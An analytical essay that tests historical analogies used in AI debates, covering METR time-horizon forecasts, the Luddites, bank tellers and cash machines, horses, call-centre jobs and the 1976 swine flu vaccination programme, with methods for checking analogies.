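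The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, equal multiples are also not equally difficult, and going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both problems affect forecasts of when AI will reach a particular level, but neither makes the recent improvement look like a slowdown.

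A financial collapse is still possible. Customers also bought expert systems for a while and then stopped. Investors may have paid for more growth than will come, as they did with internet companies before the crash of 2000. Many of those companies failed while people's use of the internet kept growing. Someone who expects a new winter should therefore say whether they mean falling share prices, falling sales or stalled research. To show that sales are falling or research has stalled, they would need evidence such as customers cancelling contracts or time horizons levelling off. In late 2026, sales and abilities were both still growing fast.

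### When past success becomes an answer to every doubt

The success of deep learning has encouraged the opposite mistake, which is to argue that because experts were wrong to write off neural networks, people who doubt AI today will be wrong too. Like the Galileo analogy, this argument counts a rejected idea that later succeeded and leaves out the ones that failed. It also ignores how neural networks changed. Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, and a single-layer perceptron still cannot compute exclusive-or, but researchers built different networks and found a way to train them.

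People who were right about deep learning have also been wrong about what would follow. Hinton worked on neural networks when most of the field ignored them. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with forecasts by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about what AI would do by the end of 2025. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by August came true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so this is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are wrong.

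Some of those misses were mainly errors in timing. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has a similar record. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July.

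Some present doubts also rest on new evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One likely reason, given in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs are messier. Naam's comparison is a good argument against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job, but it is not evidence that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's internal figure also rose between June and October.

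The clearest remaining weakness is in work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may close. The history of perceptrons cannot show whether it will, but METR can repeat the experiment with each new model and see whether its staff start using the resulting tests.

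## Luddites, cash machines and the future of work

People who worry that AI will take their jobs often hear that workers have feared machines for two centuries, yet more people have jobs now than ever. The introduction to *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen* (2020), a podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a bold version of this argument. It states that innovations in industries from textiles to banking "have always produced the opposite result" of the one alarmists fear, because they expanded the labour force.

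There is much stronger historical evidence that a machine can destroy the trade it enters while other trades grow than that it can increase work in that trade. Unlike comparisons with past panics over new media, the argument also rests on a cause that we can check for in a new case. Machines make things cheaper, and people then buy more of them.

### What the Luddites objected to

Today "Luddite" means someone who dislikes new technology or cannot use it. The original Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers, many of whom used machines every day. Between 1811 and 1816 they broke employers' machines in the English Midlands and North, and signed their threats in the name of Ned Ludd, a mythical leader. Their complaints differed by region.

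| Region | Workers | What they attacked | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | Stocking knitters | Knitting frames | Pay cuts, untrained workers and shoddy goods |
| Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears | Shearing machines | Machines that did their job |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers and others | Power looms and mills | Falling earnings and expensive food |

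In 1811 the Midland knitters objected to employers who paid less than the customary rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, or made stockings that soon fell apart because they were cut from wide sheets of fabric and sewn up. They were not resisting a new invention, since the knitting frame was already more than 200 years old. They often spared the frames of employers who paid properly. In 1812 they backed a bill to regulate the trade, which the House of Commons passed but the Lords rejected.

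The Yorkshire croppers are closer to the modern meaning of "Luddite", because they did want to keep a machine out. They were also right that it would take away work. By the historian E. P. Thompson's figures, about three quarters of Yorkshire's 3,378 croppers had no work or only part-time work in 1817, although a slump after the Napoleonic Wars was part of the cause. Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

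The Luddite knitters were arguing about pay and quality, and the croppers were not predicting Britain's long-term employment. Yet people who call a critic of AI a Luddite usually mean that the critic is wrong about where progress leads. A closer modern counterpart of the knitters would be a translator who uses software every day but objects when an agency cuts translators' pay and sells unchecked machine translations.

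### How long wages lagged behind output

Most British workers eventually became much better off, but historians disagree about how long it took. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen called the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

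Avent wrote in *The third great wave* that the first two industrial revolutions caused plenty of pain but "ultimately benefited everyone". But a cropper who was 30 in 1812 would have been 58 by the end of Allen's pause.

The length of the pause depends heavily on how historians measure prices. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein rebuilt the cost-of-living figures in 1998 and found that the average working-class family had gained less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark then produced a series showing larger gains, and Allen replied that the difference came largely from Clark's price index.

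More recently, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied men who were paid by the year and argued that estimates based on daily wages understate incomes in the industrial period, because people were working more days. That would shorten the pause in income growth, but income gained by working more days doesn't show that pay rose for the same work.

War and population growth influenced wages as well as machines. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and the population of England and Wales doubled between 1801 and 1851. Without the new industries, wages might have fallen.

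Even some people who are optimistic about jobs accept that pay lagged. James Bessen, the podcast's guest, studies technology and work at Boston University. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he wrote that factory wages stagnated for decades until technical skills and training became standardised, and then rose sharply. Anyone who cites the Industrial Revolution as evidence that AI will create jobs should also consider that pay may take decades to catch up.

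### Cash machines and bank tellers

In June 2011 President Barack Obama used cash machines as an example of technology that eliminates jobs, because people use them instead of going to a bank teller. Conversable Economist (2015) countered with Bessen's data, which showed that the number of American tellers had held steady or risen slightly as the machines spread. According to Econlife (2015), the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

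Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but 13 in 2004, and the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services, which made them more valuable to the bank.

We can check how far the extra branches made up for the smaller staff. Suppose a city had 100 branches in 1988:

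1988: 100 branches × 20 tellers = 2,000 tellers

2004: 143 branches × 13 tellers = 1,859 tellers

On these figures, the new branches offset most of the loss, but the city still had 7 percent fewer tellers. It would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep them all. The national number of tellers could still have risen, because it covers different years and includes places outside cities. Total American employment grew by about 27 percent between 1985 and 2002, so tellers made up a shrinking share of the workforce even while their number rose.

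Since then, the number of tellers has fallen sharply. The table compares later years with the 500,000 tellers of 1985. The 2002 count and the next three come from the 2002, 2007, 2011 and 2020 editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages*. The last two figures are from the bureau's current guide to the occupation.

| End date | Tellers | Change since 1985 | Lesson someone might draw |
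|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 527,000 | +5% | Cash machines did no harm |
| 2007 | 608,000 | +22% | Automation creates jobs |
| 2011 | 544,000 | +9% | The gains are fading |
| 2020 | 424,000 | −15% | Automation destroys jobs slowly |
| 2025 | 339,000 | −32% | Automation destroys jobs |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | −41% | The occupation is in long decline |

The counts do not all use the same method, so small differences mean little. But the 44 percent fall between 2007 and 2025 is far too large to be a measurement error.

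The start date matters too. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, when cash machines were new. Someone who counts from 1970 can still say that teller numbers grew after the machines arrived, but total employment has roughly doubled since then.

Choosing two convenient years can also hide a turning point between them. Brookings noted that America had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. But *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) shows that the number peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. By 2017, banks had been closing more branches than they opened for several years.

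Obama was therefore wrong about the previous three decades, although teller employment had already begun to fall when he spoke. The main causes of the later decline are online and mobile banking, not the cash machines he blamed. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but many branches became unnecessary once customers could use their phones for tasks such as depositing a cheque.

Bessen's explanation was about cash machines, so defenders of the original story can fairly say that mobile phones do not refute it. But mobile banking is also automation, so they cannot use the same argument to defend the claim that automation in general protects jobs.

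It is also uncertain how much of the growth in branches was due to cash machines. Narayanan and colleagues say that deregulation, which led to a wave of bank mergers in the 1980s and 1990s, enabled the long expansion. Some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing places where banks adopted cash machines at different times but under the same rules.

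### When cheaper work means more workers

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, worked out when automation adds jobs in an industry and when it removes them. Let A be output per worker, p the price and D(p) the amount that customers buy at that price. The number of workers, L, is then

L = D(p) ÷ A

If A rises, each unit needs less labour, which reduces L. In a competitive market p also falls, so customers buy more, which increases L. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For small changes,

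percentage change in jobs ≈ (ε − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

Automation therefore adds jobs if ε is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. Bessen estimated ε for three American industries early and late in their history. The last column shows the change in jobs that those estimates imply for a 10 percent rise in output per worker, assuming that prices fall in proportion.

| Industry | Year | Elasticity | Effect on jobs |
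|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | +11% |
| | 1995 | 0.02 | −9% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +27% |
| | 1982 | 0.16 | −8% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +73% |
| | 2007 | 0.15 | −8% |

Demand becomes less elastic because people buy the most valuable things first. When cloth was expensive, many people owned few clothes, and a lower price let them buy more. Once they had enough clothes and curtains, further price cuts had little effect on how much they bought. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more workers. The number of production workers weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Foreign competition caused some of that loss, especially from the 1990s.

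An economist studying the cotton industry in 1900 would have had a century of evidence that machines create jobs for textile workers. Machines did create those jobs, but they stopped doing so once customers had enough cloth.

It can also stop in other ways. A dominant company may keep the savings as profit instead of cutting its prices. Something else may replace the whole service, as phones replaced many visits to the bank. Or a machine may do the entire job, so that higher demand creates no work for people. Bessen's model leaves out this last possibility because it has been rare. In an earlier study, Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator. This is much better evidence than a few famous examples, because the census list did not depend on how the occupations later fared. But an occupation can lose most of its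 workers without disappearing, as weaving did.

Workers who lose their jobs may find others elsewhere. By Bessen's account, American manufacturing lost 5 million jobs over the three decades before 2015, but growth in other work made up for them. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found that technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations that paid better and required more education. This supports the view that new work replaces lost jobs, but it also shows that demand shifted towards educated work. If AI can do that work too, new jobs may not arise there as they did before.

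Counting jobs also misses the fall in working hours. Full-time workers in rich countries typically worked around 60 hours a week in 1870 and work about 40 now. Most people regard this as a benefit because their pay rose. In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes predicted that the working week would fall further, to 15 hours within a century (discussed in Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*).

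### Horses and engines

People who expect AI to replace human workers often prefer a comparison with horses. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human labour could lose its importance as horses had. Steam power at first created more work for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but they also increased traffic, and horses still carried people and goods to and from the stations. By Clark's figures, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Engines that could also pull carts and ploughs then replaced them, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million were left.

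Someone in 1900 could have pointed to the growing number of working horses and argued that engines always create more work for horses. That number rose as long as there were jobs that engines could not do, and fell once engines could do most of them. Horses are therefore a counterexample to the claim that past growth in employment guarantees future growth.

As a forecast about people, however, the comparison with horses has several weaknesses, the most obvious being that horses could do only a few kinds of work. When tractors came, a farm worker could learn to drive one or move to an office. This adaptability helps people only if they can learn new work faster than AI systems can.

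A second difference is that the number of horses fell because owners stopped breeding horses they did not need, so the decline did not measure unemployment in the usual sense. People remain in the population when employers stop hiring them, so the effect on them would be lower wages, fewer hours or unemployment.

People also own property, buy things and vote. A country with very productive machines could tax the machines' owners to support everyone else, whereas horses had no say in how their owners spent the savings from replacing them. Whether governments would do this is a political question, and the history of horses is no guide to it. Customers may also want a human teacher or nurse even when a machine is cheaper, just as people still wanted horses for racing and riding.

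Economists sometimes reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it should do the work where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Comparative advantage likewise leaves work for people to do, but does not guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

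The horse is also a single case that people remember because of how it ended. It shows that a worker can become uneconomic, but not how likely that is. The two analogies differ mainly on whether people will still do some valuable tasks better or more cheaply than AI, and whether demand for those tasks will grow.

### Call centres as a test

Call centres are a good place to look for an answer, because AI systems can already talk to customers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

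The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. The timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two moved together until the release of ChatGPT. Other office employment then kept growing, while call-centre employment stalled or declined. A general downturn cannot explain this difference, although better self-service websites might explain some of it.

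Figures from the Philippines seem to point the other way. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) cites industry association figures showing that the sector added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 percent. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan warned that this total cannot isolate the effect of AI, because companies may cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more people without AI.

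Both reports can be true, because Philippine employment can grow while the world total shrinks if companies move work there from more expensive countries. AI may help them do so. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when language does. A translation tool on eBay had earlier raised international exports on the site by 17.5 percent. If companies are moving work this way, some of the new Philippine jobs were lost by other countries, so the growth is poor evidence that AI increases total call-centre work.

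The industry has also lowered its own expectations. Philippine outsourcing as a whole employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and originally aimed for 2.5 million by 2028, but the best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of an ambitious target, and notes that proposed American restrictions on moving call centres abroad could also discourage hiring. Ammachchi (2026) reported in *The Philippine Paradox* in July that the industry's revenue was still rising while its employment growth slowed.

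Bessen's formula helps explain what would have to happen for call-centre jobs to last. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, a company would need about 13 percent fewer workers. To keep them all, it would have to handle 15 percent more problems. Cheaper support may lead companies to answer more questions or stay open longer, but few customers want to contact a company more often because support costs the company less. Demand is therefore probably less elastic than it was for cloth in 1810. When AI handles customers without human help, more demand may not create any work for people.

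Evidence from the wider economy is more reassuring so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI strongly replaced workers in particular tasks but had only modest effects on total employment, because companies that adopted it became more productive and needed more labour. Punongbayan also cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States. However, a Stanford study published in August found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mainly because of weaker hiring. The study presents this as descriptive evidence, not proof that AI was the cause.

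Even when people find other work, they may be worse off. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of the call-centre workers who changed occupation moved into technical support, software or similar jobs, where typical pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Anyone judging by total employment alone would count both moves as successes.

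These results cover AI systems that companies were already using, many of them much weaker than the latest ones. Given how quickly METR's time horizons have lengthened, employment figures for 2025 are a poor guide to what newer models will do. Researchers could learn more by tracking how many customer problems companies resolve as well as how many people they employ. If both rise, cheaper service is creating work, as it did in the early cotton industry. If companies resolve more problems with fewer people, call-centre workers are in the same position as bank tellers after 2007.

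## Recurring distortions and ways to check an analogy

Seven faults explain most of the misleading analogies in the earlier cases. For each fault, the table lists a question that exposes it and cases where it appeared.

| Fault | Question that exposes it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Do records from the time support the story? | The 1970s cooling consensus; the three-in-a-million calculation |
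| Selection on the outcome | Why did this case come to mind, and how did similar cases end? | Galileo; lists of regulatory false alarms |
| Hindsight bias | What could people have known when they decided? | Fermi's 10 percent; the race against Germany |
| Wrong causal lesson | What shows that this cause, and not another, produced the outcome? | The bet on metal prices; the book *Perceptrons* |
| Convenient end date | Does the lesson survive if the story stops ten years later? | Bank tellers; working horses |
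| Missing conditions in the target | What did the outcome depend on, and is it present now? | Asilomar; the atomic energy agency |
| Target defined to fit | Would an opponent describe the present case this way? | AGI as a weapon; nanotechnology |

Some of these faults tend to occur together. Selection on the outcome often comes with hindsight bias, because people who pick a case for how it ended usually judge everyone in it by that ending too. A convenient end date can produce a wrong causal lesson. For example, an account of bank tellers that stops in 2007 makes cash machines look like a source of jobs. People who define the target to fit the source seldom notice missing conditions. Someone who already thinks of AGI as a weapon is unlikely to ask whether it has the other features that made the Manhattan Project work.

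Several of the analogies are only partly faulty. Semmelweis's critics did reject a cheap precaution, the millennium bug was a false alarm only for some organisations, and the comparison with asbestos holds for some nanotubes. The history of horses is also useful as a counterexample, though not as a forecast.

Factual errors are often the easiest fault to check, yet some survive for generations. Hill's *Lessons from history* gives examples from science policy. Advocates of prizes for inventors cite the Longitude Prize, supposedly won by the clockmaker John Harrison, but historians who studied the British Board of Longitude say there was no such prize. People who want scientists left to follow their curiosity cite James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but Maxwell's work owed a good deal to the markets and technologies of the time. A telegraphist, Oliver Heaviside, gave the equations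 their familiar form and published them in an electrical trade journal in 1885.

### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who both taught at Harvard, published their method for checking analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They thought that officials would use history in their decisions "whether they knew any or not", as Wang and Oreskes quote them. They therefore designed checks that a busy official could carry out in an afternoon:

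1. Sort what people are saying about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. An analogy often enters a discussion as a presumption that everyone treats as known.
2. Write down every analogy that people are using, and list the likenesses and differences between each one and the present.
3. Trace the history of the issue from its beginning. Neustadt and May advised officials to ask "What's the story?" before "What's the problem?", and to put the main events on a timeline.
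4. Test the presumptions. Ask people what odds they would give, and what new fact, by what date, would change their minds.

President Truman's decision on Korea illustrates the second step. According to The Good Men Project, Truman recalled Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. In all three cases, nobody stopped the aggressor and worse followed. A useful list would also have included a case in which an aggressor took one territory and went no further.

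Listing differences also forces people to say which ones matter. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) points out that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons and Russia does. Anyone who uses Munich to argue against concessions over Ukraine is therefore claiming, usually without saying so, that this difference is unimportant. They may be right, but that is harder to defend than the general claim that the two situations are alike. The article suggests that governments use panels of historians if they have time, and that everyone else ask a version of the last question above: what new evidence would make this analogy implausible?

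The method gives no rule for weighing similarities against differences, so users still need Hesse and Bartha's test of whether a difference breaks the causal connection. It also starts from whatever analogies people happen to remember.

### Choosing the cases first

A researcher can avoid relying on memory by choosing cases before looking at their outcomes. The researcher first defines the kind of case by features visible at the start and lists every case that fits, preferably from a source compiled at the time, then looks up how each one ended. Bessen's study of the occupations in the 1950 census worked this way.

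If the list is long enough, it also gives a base rate. Using such a rate to make a forecast is called reference-class forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave an example in 1993. Kahneman had been on a team writing a school course on decision-making, and every member expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert already knew about those teams when he made his forecast, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's because he was thinking only about this project.

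Choosing a reference class is difficult because every case belongs to many. A new AI model is a computer program, a commercial product, a general-purpose technology and a possible weapon, and past outcomes differ from class to class. The cases in a narrow class are more like the present one, but there may be only two or three of them, while a broad class has more cases, many of them irrelevant. No formula determines which class to use, but a forecaster can prefer classes whose members share the cause in question, work out the rate for several of them, and report the whole range. If one class gives 5 percent and another gives 60 percent, the forecaster should say that past cases don't settle the question.

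A further check is to ask how much likelier the evidence is if the analogy holds than if it does not. In a form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | analogy holds) ÷ P(evidence | analogy fails)

Investors invested heavily in the railroads and are now doing the same with AI, but they have also put large sums into ventures that failed. If heavy investment is as likely in ventures that fail as in those that succeed, the likelihood ratio is 1, and this similarity should not change anyone's forecast.

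### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. One sick recruit died after going on an overnight hike. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, suspected an influenza epidemic, and the senior Army doctor sent samples to the state laboratory. Most of the influenza cases were an ordinary strain called Victoria, but in four, including the dead recruit's, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a virus that normally infected pigs. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

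*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the programme, reconstructs what happened next. By early March investigators knew of one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 recruits who had caught the virus. Fort Dix held 19,000 people, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006). Searches of the surrounding towns, other Army camps and foreign countries had found no further spread.

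When the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March, Reuel Stallones, one of its members, summed up the argument for acting: a new strain was passing from person to person, a pandemic had always followed a new strain, and for the first time there was enough knowledge and time to vaccinate everyone. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these figures. Another member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

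The danger sounded greater each time someone passed the message on. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo calling a pandemic "a strong possibility" and giving the 1918 death toll as its second fact. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews also gave President Gerald Ford a new book about the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole country. Nobody spoke, though one of them later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander was absent because the organisers had left him off the list. Ford announced the programme that afternoon alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

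Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart disease died soon after their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found nothing wrong with the vaccine. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the agency should have published this base rate beforehand.

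More than 40 million people received the vaccine within about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. The pandemic never came, and investigators traced every case of swine flu they found to pigs, except one in Missouri. But doctors had begun to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

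By January 1977 officials estimated that swine flu vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about 11 times as likely. The risk was still small, at about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every 2 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, gives a similar figure for 1976. For later influenza vaccines it reports estimates ranging from no proven link to one extra case per million. It also reports that influenza is more likely to cause the syndrome than the vaccine.

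### What the checks would have shown in March 1976

The first of Neustadt and May's steps would have produced something like this:

| | On 10 March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | The virus had passed between recruits, and investigators had found no spread beyond the base |
| Unclear | Whether the virus would return, how many it would kill, and what rare side effects might appear among 200 million people |
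| Presumed | Pandemics come about every 11 years, every new strain causes one, and vaccination cannot wait for a second outbreak |

The presumption about timing came partly from Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist. In the *New York Times* that February, he pointed to the outbreaks of 1946, 1957 and 1968, each 11 years apart, and warned that another was due. This pattern depended on a convenient starting date. A timeline beginning in 1918 would have shown a 28-year gap before the 1946 outbreak. Moreover, *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* counts only three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and the gaps of 39 and 11 years between them do not form a cycle.

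Stallones selected on the outcome when he said that a pandemic had always followed a new strain. Scientists knew about the earlier strains because they had spread around the world. The Fort Dix strain was discovered because two doctors made a bet, and similar outbreaks could have died out earlier without being identified. Choosing a different reference class would also have led to a very different answer.

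| Reference class | Record | What it suggested in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| New strains that scientists knew about because they had spread | All caused pandemics | Near certainty, but only because of how the cases were found |
| Years from 1918 to 1975 | 3 pandemics in 58 years | About 5 percent for any one year |
| Recent human infections with pig viruses | Two instances, in 1974 and 1975, with no wider spread | A low chance, although the virus had not passed among hundreds of people |
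| Pandemics since 1918, judged by severity | One of three was catastrophic | Even a pandemic would probably be milder than 1918 |

None of these rates is reliable, but together they fit the advisers' private range of 2 to 20 percent much better than they fit Mathews's forecast.

The new virus's resemblance to the 1918 virus was weak evidence that it would be deadly. Scientists believed that viruses of this type had kept infecting people through the 1920s, when the illness was mild. They would therefore have expected a mild descendant to have much the same surface proteins as a deadly one, so finding those proteins barely changed the odds. The death at Fort Dix seemed worrying because only about a dozen men were known to have been ill, but if 500 men had caught the virus, the death rate was about 0.2 percent. Many victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could by then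 treat with antibiotics.

Officials also combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would kill on the scale of 1918:

P(another 1918) = P(pandemic) × P(as deadly as 1918, if there is a pandemic)

Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers had the same low figure in mind for both chances. The chance of another 1918 pandemic was 1 in 2,500 if each was 2 percent, and 1 in 25 if each was 20 percent.

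An official who accepted the advisers' odds could still have favoured vaccinating everyone over doing nothing. Using Mathews's figure of a million deaths, the expected toll at those odds is between 400 and 40,000 deaths, not counting those from a milder pandemic. At the rates measured later, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 1,900 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and about 100 deaths.

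But officials had a third option, which was to make the vaccine and wait to use it. Only manufacturing faced an urgent deadline, because the companies had just finished producing the next winter's vaccine and needed to order more eggs to make another. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have treated production and injection as separate decisions. They suggest a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Alexander had asked for such a trigger but got no answer, and Neustadt and May later made the question part of their general method.

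A trigger would also have given officials a way to use the evidence that arrived over the summer. Suppose the chance of a pandemic in March was 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no other outbreak by October, after the Southern Hemisphere's winter, was 1 in 5 if a pandemic was coming and almost certain if not. Seeing no outbreak would then have lowered the odds to 1 to 45, or about 2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but any reasonable ones would have lowered the estimate. Yet Ford's advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which was as true in August as in March and gave him no reason to reconsider.

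Officials used the comparison with 1918 to judge how bad the danger might be, but their confidence in the remedy came largely from polio. Before endorsing the plan, Sencer's superior consulted Sabin, whose polio vaccine had reached 100 million Americans over two seasons. *Reflections* lists the important differences between vaccinating against polio and against influenza. Polio vaccine protected people for years against a stable, well-understood disease. Influenza vaccine worked for about a year, the virus kept changing, and many other viruses caused the same symptoms. Vaccinated people would still catch illnesses they called flu, and might conclude that the vaccine had failed.

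### The defence of those who decided

Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the decision 30 years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Millar had helped run the programme at the CDC. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to do too much than too little, and that if the virus had spread, the protection would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. They also point out that in 1918 the widespread outbreaks came months after the first one at an Army camp, so a quiet spring was not reassuring. Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, as the best use of the available science in an unprecedented situation.

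Their main argument against stockpiling was that the vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, and by then influenza could have spread through a city and air travellers could have carried it across the country. But sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. In 1957 and 1968, about three or four months passed between the virus's arrival in the United States and the peak of the epidemic, so waiting would have been risky but might have worked. When another swine virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, most of the vaccine reached Americans after the autumn peak. That delay came from manufacturing, so it is a reason to make vaccine early, which Alexander had never opposed.

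Sencer and Millar also say that the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. Sencer's 1976 memo contradicts this. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory work on the virus, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that nobody at the March meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the 1918 virus. The comparison therefore reached the president though no adviser had defended it.

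*The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) reports a later estimate that each infected person at Fort Dix passed the virus to an average of 1.1 or 1.2 others. An epidemic can grow only if this number is above 1, and the estimate is so close to 1 that the virus was probably too weak to cause a major epidemic. Nobody had the estimate in 1976, so blaming officials for not knowing it would be hindsight bias. Krause, who directed the federal institute for infectious diseases and supported the programme, notes that critics later accused him of reacting too slowly to AIDS. Anyone who had learned from 1976 only that officials should avoid overreacting would have been badly prepared for AIDS.

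### Does checking help?

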